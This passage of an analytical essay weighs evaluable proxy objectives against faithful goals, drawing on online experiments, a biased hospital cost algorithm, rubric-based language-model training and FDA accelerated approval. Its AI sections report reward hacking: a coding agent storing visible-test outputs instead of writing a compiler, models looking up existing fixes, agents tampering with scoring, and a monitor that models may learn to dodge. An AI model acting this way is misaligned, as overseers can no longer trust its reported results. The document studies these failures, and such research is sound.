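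So Google's correlations may be inflated while its ranking of metrics is still roughly right. That depends on noise inflating the correlations of good proxies more than those of bad ones, which isn't guaranteed. People who click a lot on a website also tend to buy a lot, but a misleading headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. Shared noise would then make clicks look like a better proxy for purchases than they are, and a company that didn't remove the noise would choose the wrong metric.

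The noise can also inflate a company's later estimate of how well its choice worked. At Zalando, the estimated reward from acting on the chosen proxies was 0.562 when the decision and the result were based on the same customers, but 0.249 when they were based on different customers. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) makes the related point that noise amplifies the winner's curse for proxy metrics. Google's comparison of its combined proxy with the north star may overstate the proxy's performance for the same reason.

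### Larger experiments and stricter thresholds

The best proxy also depends on how much data there is. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* defines a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

$$\text{quality}=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise variance}/\text{signal variance}}}$$

The signal variance is how much the true effects on the proxy vary between experiments. The noise variance falls in proportion to the number of users. With invented numbers, a faithful but noisy metric and a precise but less faithful one compare as follows:

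| Metric | True correlation $\rho$ | Noise-to-signal ratio | Quality | Quality with 16 times as many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Precise | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A team would make better decisions with the more precise, less faithful metric in the smaller experiment, but the faithful metric is far better in the larger one. A company that picks the precise metric while its experiments are small and keeps it as they grow will therefore lose more and more by not switching.

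Chou asks how to weight a proxy when the north star is available but noisy. He finds the weights that bring the largest expected gain in the north star if the company launches a change only when the weighted average is significantly above zero. For reasonably large experiments they are approximately proportional to

$$\left(\Sigma+(1+z^2)\frac{2\Omega}{n}\right)^{-1}\Gamma$$

$\Sigma$ describes how the true effects on the metrics vary across experiments, $\Omega$ describes the noise per user, and $n$ is the number of users in each group. $\Gamma$ measures how closely each metric's true effects follow those on the north star. $z$ is the cutoff for significance, and raising it affects the weights in the same way as shrinking the experiment. Moving from a rule that launches on any positive estimate ($z=0$) to one that allows a 5% chance of a false positive ($z=1.645$) multiplies the noise term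 by 3.7, which is equivalent to having 73% fewer users.

With the settings of Chou's simulations and 10,000 users in each group, the formula puts 6% of the weight on the proxy when any positive estimate is enough. The weight rises to 21% at the 5% standard and 33% at a 1% standard. The percentages depend on the units of the two metrics, but the direction of the change does not. Chou notes that the shift towards precise proxies can come at the expense of better-aligned ones. A demand for stronger evidence can therefore displace the objective without anybody being careless, because the less faithful weights are the best ones for a company that insists on the stricter standard.

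If a company judges changes only by a proxy and ignores the north star, more data can make its decisions worse. Chou simulated changes that had no effect on the north star. A company that judged them by the north star would wrongly launch 5%, whatever the size of the experiment. Using the proxy instead would increase that share, and it would rise further with the number of users unless the two metrics were perfectly aligned. With unlimited data it would approach 50%, because the proxy does rise in half of these cases and a large experiment always detects it.

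Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests in which the north star was "plays" and the proxy was "clicks". Clicks changed significantly in about 60% of the comparisons and plays in about 25%. The best mixture put 52% of the weight on clicks at the typical size of 5 million users per group, but about 90% on plays at 25 million. He estimated that judging by clicks alone would increase plays more than judging by plays alone, at every size that Netflix used, and that the mixture would beat both.

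### Predicting two months from two weeks

A company can also make its goal easier to evaluate by measuring it sooner. One way is to use a surrogate index, which predicts a long-term outcome from short-term data. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested one on 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 changed versions of the product. Their index used each member's daily values of a metric over the first 14 days to predict that member's average over 63 days. They then compared the conclusions from the predictions with those from the full 63 days.

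The two agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had a significantly positive effect, a significantly negative one or neither. But about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so an analyst who always answered "no effect" would have been right that often. Of the versions that an analyst using the index would have launched, 79% also had a significant positive effect at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all versions that had such an effect. An analyst using it would not have launched any version that turned out to be significantly harmful.

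This was a fairly easy test. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the prediction and the outcome share data as well as noise. The index also uses early values of the same metric it predicts, so the test provides little evidence about replacing one quantity with another, as doctors do when they use HbA1c in place of survival.

Missing 35% of the successes may still be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for it, while two-week tests could allow up to four times as many. This assumes the company has enough further ideas of the same quality. A hospital cannot try hundreds of treatment policies and keep the winners, so a missed success would be harder to replace.

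### How often the direction reverses

Sigerson and colleagues base their account on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and harm in the long run, or the reverse. They agreed that reversals are probably overrepresented in publications "because they are more interesting". Microsoft researchers had earlier looked for an experiment in which a significant result became significant in the opposite direction, and could not find one.

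The experts also thought it was often hard to find a better proxy than the short-term version of the goal. Google's combined proxy is an exception, since it detected far more of the changes in daily active users than the short-term count did.

This is useful evidence from people who have seen thousands of unpublished results, but Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that few platforms have many long experiments, so the platforms' checks often lack the statistical power to reveal a bad proxy. The experts reported seldom seeing a reversal, but most of their experiments ended before a slow one could have appeared.

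The reversals they do know of are concentrated in a few areas: changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. In the first two, a company can raise the quick measure by using up something that measure leaves out, such as users' trust or willingness to come back. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group.

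Facebook saw the opposite pattern when it stopped using some quality measures, including those against clickbait, to rank posts for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more posts appearing on their screens. After two years they were less active than other users. Zito and colleagues defined the long term as the last week of a 30-day experiment, and by that definition removing the measures would have counted as a success.

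## Evidence from AI systems trained on what can be scored

Google, Netflix and Facebook mostly used metrics to choose between changes their engineers had already designed, whereas training an AI system on a metric searches for whatever behaviour scores well. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning will therefore serve easily measured goals much better than hard-to-measure ones.

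Christiano compares goals that are easy to confuse. Persuading someone is easier than helping them work out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Trial and error works well for persuasion, since a system can try many messages and count how many people each one convinces, but it works badly for helping people find the truth, because nobody can quickly count how often that succeeds. Institutions already lean towards goals they can measure, and he expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency.

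The argument holds even if designers do not prefer measurable goals. A company that cared equally about persuading its customers and informing them would still get better at persuading them.

Christiano presents this as one way things could go wrong. In the essay's comments, he writes that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman, also commenting, argues that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to put things right, for instance by undoing the effects of systems that maximise clicks. People would first have to notice the problem, and Christiano thinks the outcomes might still look fine to anyone watching.

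Plenty of evidence shows that AI systems learn to exploit flaws in the measures they are trained on. But the case against choosing objectives for evaluability depends on why developers chose those measures, and evidence about that is scarcer. A system would exploit a flawed measure just as much if its developer had chosen it out of habit.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for programmes that give extra nursing time and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients and the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients whose scores were at or above the 97th percentile qualified for the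 programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably in part because Black patients had worse access to care and less trust in doctors. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

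Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately, which was its stated objective. The harm came from the choice of that objective, not from the algorithm exploiting a loophole. A hospital that tested only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would have found little wrong with it.

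Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same records, changing only the outcome to predict. For each one, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions in this group | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
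| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The hospital already had data for all three outcomes, so a designer who needed a recorded outcome could still have chosen an objective much closer to illness than total cost.

Ease of measurement was probably one of several reasons for choosing cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe cost as well measured and readily available in insurance claims. But the programme aimed partly to save money, and predicting cost was the industry convention. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A company that switched to predicting illness would have risked looking worse in that comparison, as the first column of the table suggests.

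The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so this measure may also understate their needs. The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most from it, but none of the three outcomes measured that benefit, because health systems assumed that the sickest patients would gain the most.

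Human review did little to correct the error. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting a combination of health and cost instead, and this change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They then began working with the company, unpaid, on a better measure of health for a future version. The 84% reduction comes from a test on past data, so it does not show how much patients' care later improved.

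### Training on a rubric

Developers of language models often use verifiable rewards, meaning that an automatic check such as an answer key or a set of software tests scores each attempt. This works well for mathematics and programming, but a question like "What should I do about my back pain?" has no answer key. For such questions, developers increasingly write a rubric, which is a list of specific criteria for a good answer, and have another language model check which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share that it meets:

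$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the checker marks the answer as meeting it and 0 otherwise.

A model can score well without giving better answers if the checker awards credit wrongly or if the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these two causes. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and separately on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger, more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B.

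A panel of three leading models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap in scores had to come from the checker. On answers from before training, the weak checker's judgments matched the panel's on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong checker's matched on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the checker had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected:

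| Checker | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak checker, most of the new credit was undeserved. The checker might give credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or only implied a claim. Both checkers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

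On a measure of agreement with medical experts where 100 is perfect, the weak checker scored 76.3, the strong one 80.2 and the panel's unanimous verdict 80.5. The modest difference in accuracy between the two checkers on ordinary answers became large once a model was trained against the checker.

The weak checker's scores also didn't reveal the problem, because they kept rising until about the end of training. But on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions graded with doctors' rubrics, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong checker reached 0.316.

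### A good checker with an incomplete rubric

Better measurement may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers from the original model with answers from the model trained on medical questions with the strong checker. The three panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

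The panel members also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without using the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues think the cause is what the rubrics reward. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. They point out that a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but can hardly list every way it might mislead.

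Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine for facts to include and one for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10. A long answer with eight of the facts and three false statements scores 8, even if the checker makes no mistakes. Training pushed the model toward the second kind of answer. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. It met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the avoidance criteria, down slightly from 51.6%.

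Of the experiments on AI systems, this one comes closest to isolating the choice of objective, because a large loss of quality remains after a strong checker removes most of the measurement error. It also suggests that if rubric writers include what is easy to specify and check, rubrics will favour completeness over accuracy and brevity, much as test-based bonuses favour basic skills over creative thinking in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The imbalance can vary, though. In HealthBench's rubrics, avoidance criteria carried 22.5% of the weight.

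It is uncertain how much worse the answers became, because no human compared them overall. The judges were told to rate conciseness, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. A long answer will contain more errors than a short one even if the same proportion of its claims are false. As the model met more inclusion criteria, its answers tended to contain more false claims (correlation 0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). Some of the drop in factual correctness may therefore be another effect of length. A patient might still object to an answer that is nearly three times as long and contains more mistakes.

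Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They did not test their explanation by training a model on a more balanced rubric, or train one directly on the judges' overall preferences. Their results show that the rubric diverged from the judges' view of quality, but not that a less checkable objective would have produced better answers.

A stronger checker helped even according to the judges that ignored the rubric. GPT-5.4, one member of the panel, rated overall quality on medical questions as falling by 2.26 points with the weak checker and 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points. Measuring a given objective more precisely can therefore bring a system closer to the intended goal, even if choosing that objective because it can be measured precisely moves the system further away.

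Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a low-compute way to decide when to stop training. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then calculate the probability it assigns to those answers when it can't. This probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score in all four runs, so a developer could use it to tell when a weak checker has stopped being useful. But it does not detect an incomplete rubric. With the strong checker, it kept improving until the end of training, although judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

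Models exploit only some of a checker's flaws. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that deliberately gives a checker known biases. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises experiments of this kind in which models learned to exploit six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Models took longer to exploit biases that were less connected to the task. This fits Shang and colleagues' result that an error does little harm if the model hardly ever gives the answers the error affects.

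### Software that passes the tests it can see

Programming tests are about as evaluable as an objective can be, since a computer can run them thousands of times with little effort. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how well they represent what a user wants, using 30 tasks that range from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An AI agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Zhao and colleagues then run hidden tests that combine the same features, as a real user would, and call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

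Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. For one agent, Claude Code, the average gap between visible and hidden results was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how it searched for solutions. Gaps were larger for larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

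The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One agent's version mostly stored the correct outputs for the visible tests and did no real translation. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine but unfinished compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure picked the version with the higher visible score.

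Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. This can happen without any incentive to cheat, because combining features is harder than writing them separately. "Reward hacking gap" is therefore a somewhat loaded name, because the gap also includes ordinary lack of skill.

Zhao and colleagues partly separated the two explanations by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On a database task, this reduced the gap from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the tests covered it. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it barely changed. An incomplete measure was therefore the main problem in some tasks, while in others the agent probably couldn't have built what the user wanted even with better tests.

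Zhao and colleagues tested finished models, but developers also train on such tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models describes training a model to fix bugs in real software projects. Some of its successes came from looking up existing solutions. The team therefore built a monitor that reviewed everything the model did during an attempt and penalised suspicious behaviour. The averages over three benchmarks, where the first row is the sum of the other two, were:

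| Outcome | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A developer who compared the two models only by how often they passed the tests would have picked the one trained without the monitor. The improvement in honest passes is probably real but may be smaller than it looks. The Qwen team used the same monitor to set penalties during training and to assess the results afterwards, so the model could have learned to avoid only the behaviour the monitor recognised. The team tried to limit this by regularly adding new patterns of behaviour to the monitor.

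### Why developers choose checkable objectives

Most of these results concern how training exploits an objective. The Qwen team gives the most direct account of how developers choose one. They write that most training of AI agents relies on automatic checks, so researchers rewrite tasks to suit the checks, drop tasks that are hard to evaluate automatically, or score only some aspects of the work. In their view, this creates a systematic gap between the training tasks and the varied requests real users make. Evaluability does determine the objective here, according to people who train such systems, but they do not say how many tasks developers drop or how much worse the resulting models are.

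Mahmoud and colleagues note that weak checkers remain common partly because strong ones are much more expensive to run. A developer may therefore know of a better measure and still not use it for millions of training attempts.

Dropping tasks can also be sensible. The Qwen team used a language model to find programming tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests. Removing these tasks improved the trained model on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. Many of the tasks that the model had never solved were defective rather than difficult. Whether leaving out tasks does harm depends on why they were hard to evaluate, as it does with patients whom doctors almost never treat.

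The team also tried an objective that is much harder to check. They collected 125,528 records of professional engineers working with a coding assistant and used the engineers' replies as feedback. Most of it was uninformative: 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on the replies still improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. Developers are therefore not confined to objectives with a clean automatic check. (A language model had to classify the replies, so this signal was a proxy too.)

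Christiano's argument also implies that abilities should grow faster where people can check the results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) offers some support, reporting that training on long tasks tends to stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify. In the rubric experiment, completeness improved while the less heavily rewarded qualities declined. But on SpecBench, more capable models also did considerably better on the hidden tests, which suggests that this effect has a limit. Skills that developers build by training on checkable tasks may carry over to work that nobody checks.

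Growth rates would be hard to compare in general because the argument concerns goals that lack a good measure, such as helping people find the truth. Slow progress on these goals would be difficult to distinguish from progress that the available tests do not detect.

### The faults of less checkable rewards

When no check exists, developers often train a reward model on people's choices between answers. The reward model can capture qualities that nobody has managed to write down, such as tone, but it also learns whatever else correlates with those choices. If it learns to favour length, training with it will produce longer answers whether or not they are better.

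The Qwen team saw the problem of length when training models to build web pages. Judges that scored only the code and still images favoured longer code, so the models wrote increasingly long code. The team then built a judge that used a browser to click through each page and based its scores on what happened. Models trained with this judge got higher test scores, and their code length stayed stable. In a separate test, using the same judge to select training examples raised human evaluators' score for a model from 78 to 84. Checking the page's behaviour made the objective easier to verify and closer to what a user wants.

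Rubrics can also work better than reward models. *Checking the Checkers* describes a checklist-based judge that trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard test. If the realistic alternative to a rubric is a reward model with hidden preferences, choosing the more checkable objective may be an improvement, despite the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

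Failures are also harder to see without a firm check. *Checking the Checkers* summarises another experiment, in which models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring learned to write answers that also fooled a separate, more trusted judge. They won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Hidden software tests can expose a fake compiler immediately, but a bad essay that every available judge likes may pass as good. Published examples of reward hacking therefore probably over-represent checkable tasks.

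Even when tasks can be checked, developers have a lot of influence over how often AI agents cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) includes a test of cheating on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, so the rate can vary widely even within one company.

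We cannot tell from these figures which differences in training were responsible. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations. The monitor could miss cases, so AISI treats the rates it found as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape this behaviour, and that capability alone does not explain it.

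A low rate of cheating does not show that a model's objective was a good one. The medical model that learned to write longer answers also met more of its criteria when scored by a strong checker. It broke no rules and tampered with nothing, so a test for cheating would probably have found nothing wrong with it.

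## How to weigh a reliable guarantee against a faithful goal

The best case for evaluability is that an objective nobody can check offers no protection against a bad policy. If a hospital chose quality of life after discharge as its objective but could not estimate how well a policy achieves it, a system could harm patients for years without anyone noticing. Prasad and colleagues treat this as a limit that applies whatever the designer wants, because only some objectives allow both optimisation and a guarantee.

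Searching for the best policy adds to the danger through the winner's curse. Suppose a hospital compares 100 policies that are all as good as current care, and its estimate of each one's advantage has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 units. The highest of the 100 estimates will average about 5 units, so the hospital will probably adopt a policy that looks much better than current care but is no better.

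### A choice between two policies

Suppose policy A is better than policy B by 1 unit on the intended goal, and the hospital's estimate of the difference has a standard error of 2. The hospital picks A if the estimate is above zero. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the probability of picking the better policy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{true difference}}{\text{standard error}}\right)=\Phi(0.5)\approx 0.69$$

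Now suppose the hospital can measure a proxy almost perfectly, and the policy with the better proxy score is also better on the goal in 85% of comparisons like this one. The hospital will pick the better policy 85% of the time if it follows the proxy.

The hospital would need a standard error of about 0.965 for the direct estimate to do as well as the proxy. The standard error falls in proportion to the square root of the number of records, so this takes $(2/0.965)^2$, or about 4.3 times as many records. If the standard error of 2 came from 500 usable records, the proxy is better until the hospital has about 2,150.

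The result depends heavily on the 85% figure, which the hospital can learn only by comparing the proxy with the goal in other cases. If the true figure were 65%, the noisy estimate would be the better guide.

It also matters how many people rely on the same proxy. Suppose ten hospitals face this choice between A and B. If each uses its own records, about seven will choose A. If they pool their records, there is a 94% chance that they will choose A. If they all use the proxy, there is a 15% chance that all ten will choose B, and pooling does not reduce that risk. A developer who trains one system on one proxy and sells it to a thousand hospitals takes the same risk for all of them at once.

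So far every mistake has cost 1 unit. Suppose instead that a hospital makes 100 decisions, and in five of them one policy is better by 10 units, perhaps because the other has a lethal side effect. The proxy is wrong in 15 of the 100. Those errors could be spread evenly over large and small decisions, or they could include all five large ones, which is plausible if the proxy does not register side effects. The expected total losses are:

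| Rule | Proxy errors spread evenly | Proxy wrong in all five large cases |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the proxy | 22 | 60 |
| Follow the direct estimate | 29 | 29 |
| Follow the proxy unless the direct estimate contradicts it by more than 3.5 units | 14 | 10 |

The direct estimate is poor at detecting a difference of 1 unit but almost never misses a difference of 10. The proxy's chance of being wrong, however, need not fall as the stakes rise. The mixed rule does best in both columns because it uses the proxy for small differences and the direct estimate for large ones. (Direct evidence outweighs an 85% reliable proxy once it contradicts the proxy by roughly 3.5 units, provided that their errors are unrelated.) Fleming and Powers similarly advise clinical trial investigators who choose an endpoint for its sensitivity to give particular weight to any evidence about more important outcomes, such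 as signs that a painkiller shortens lives.

### Approving drugs on a surrogate

The United States makes this trade openly when it approves some drugs. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that the pathway was a response to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when the usual trial standards delayed treatment for people with a fatal disease. Since 1992, a company has been able to sell a drug for a serious condition after showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial verifies the benefit, and can withdraw it if the trial does not.

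The law, quoted in OncLive (2025), also allows approval based on a clinical outcome that appears sooner than death or irreversible harm. According to FDA guidance, the agency considers how severe and rare the condition is and whether patients have alternatives. It therefore accepts weaker evidence where waiting would harm patients most. The example of the two policies did not include the harm from waiting.

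For years, many companies were slow to complete the confirmatory trials they had agreed to run. Federal inspectors found in 2022 that trials were behind schedule for 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials. Late that year, Congress let the FDA withdraw drugs faster and require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval. Companies must now report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year. Under later guidance, a trial generally counts as under way only if it has begun enrolling patients, and a drug's label must describe what remains uncertain about its benefits.

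Withdrawing a drug's approval does seem to have become easier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that before the reform, withdrawals contested by manufacturers took 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The one contested withdrawal since then took seven months. The FDA has also withdrawn 25 cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, although this increase began before Congress acted.

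### How many approvals held up

Most of the evidence concerns cancer drugs, which account for most accelerated approvals. Researchers count indications, each being the use of one drug for one condition. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tracks every cancer indication that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examines 90 indications from 2012 to 2020. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, a 2024 article from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes a study of 46 indications from 2013 to 2017, all of which had at least five years for their confirmatory trials.

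| Study | Converted | Withdrawn | Unresolved | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues (166 indications) | 61% | 18% | 20% | Longer survival in 34 of the 102 converted |
| Naci and colleagues (90) | 57% | 18% | 26% | Longer survival in 25 of the 51 converted |
| AACR (46) | 63% | 22% | 15% | Clinical benefit in 43% of all 46 |

The FDA can convert an accelerated approval to regular approval without a trial that measured the intended goal. Naci and colleagues found that the other 26 of their 51 converted indications were converted on surrogate endpoints. Ariadna Tibau, in Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025), says that most confirmatory trials still depend on surrogates, many of them unvalidated. In such cases the FDA accepts one proxy as confirmation of another. Edward Cliff, who presented the study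 of 46 indications, points out in the AACR article that the FDA loses much of its leverage over a company once it converts an approval.

These figures give only a wide range for how often the surrogates were wrong. Of the 132 indications in Tibau and colleagues' study that had been converted or withdrawn, the FDA had withdrawn 30, or 23%. If we count every indication without a demonstrated survival gain as a failure, the figure is 98, or 74%. The higher figure is too pessimistic because some drugs improve patients' quality of life without extending their lives, and survival gains can be hard to detect when patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug as their cancer gets worse.

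Early approval can be the right choice even if a high proportion of drugs fail. If only 26% of drugs help, early access still does more good than harm as long as the average ineffective drug does less than about a third as much harm as the average effective drug does good. This assumes equal numbers of patients on each drug and ignores the price.

Defenders of the pathway therefore prefer to count years of life. Johnson & Johnson's *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology* summarises a company-funded study of 69 cancer treatments with survival data. The study estimates that these treatments added 263,000 years of life in the United States between 2006 and 2022. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, a commentary supporting the programme, gives a range of 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions, for about 911,000 patients.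 It argues that counting years of life is more informative than sorting drugs into successes and failures, because the count weights each drug by how many people took it and how much longer they lived.

Naci and colleagues, who are more critical, made a similar calculation for Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They estimate that early access gave 178,708 patients a total of 76,164 extra years, or about five months each, compared with about three and a half months in the company's study. The two sides roughly agree on the average benefit but disagree more about whether it justifies the pathway's present form.

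The gains behind this average were very uneven. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain in Naci and colleagues' model. Of the 90 indications, 41 produced no gain and four appeared to shorten lives. Fewer than half of the patients received a drug for an indication with a demonstrated survival benefit. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Naci and colleagues had to guess some patients' indications and assigned ambiguous cases to the indication with a survival benefit, which makes the pathway look better, but they also assumed no gain wherever survival data were missing.

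In breast cancer, the average benefit of early access depended heavily on the speed of the confirmatory trials. Three of the six breast cancer indications had evidence of a survival benefit, but the 31,245 patients gained an average of only about 19 days. The effective drugs took an average of 16 months to reach a final decision, and the others took 36. As a result, far more patients received the ineffective drugs during the provisional period. The 19-day average understates the value of the effective drugs because it counts the benefit of early access only until a drug gets regular approval.

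HIV is the pathway's leading success. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the pathway with early access to antiretroviral drugs, imatinib for a form of leukaemia, and pembrolizumab (Keytruda) for several cancers. Pembrolizumab's manufacturer says the drug reached patients about three years sooner as a result. The surrogate used in HIV also had a strong rationale. The virus causes the disease, and Fleming and Powers list large, lasting reductions in the amount of virus as reasonably likely to predict benefit in some treatment settings. They classify the CD4 count, which is also easy to measure in the same patients, as only a correlate. Many patients would also have died waiting for longer trials.

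Most approvals based on surrogate endpoints lack these safeguards. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports a study that found most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogate endpoints. These approvals did not require the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval does. Accelerated approval has faults, but it at least labels its proxies as provisional.

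### Conditions for accepting a proxy

The record of accelerated approval suggests some conditions under which a designer can defend choosing an evaluable substitute. The first is that someone writes down the intended goal before anyone finds out which objectives are easy to evaluate. Fleming and Powers note that a treatment's effect on blood pressure predicts its effect on strokes very well, on heart attacks less well and on heart failure poorly. Whether blood pressure is a good proxy therefore depends on which of these outcomes the treatment is meant to prevent.

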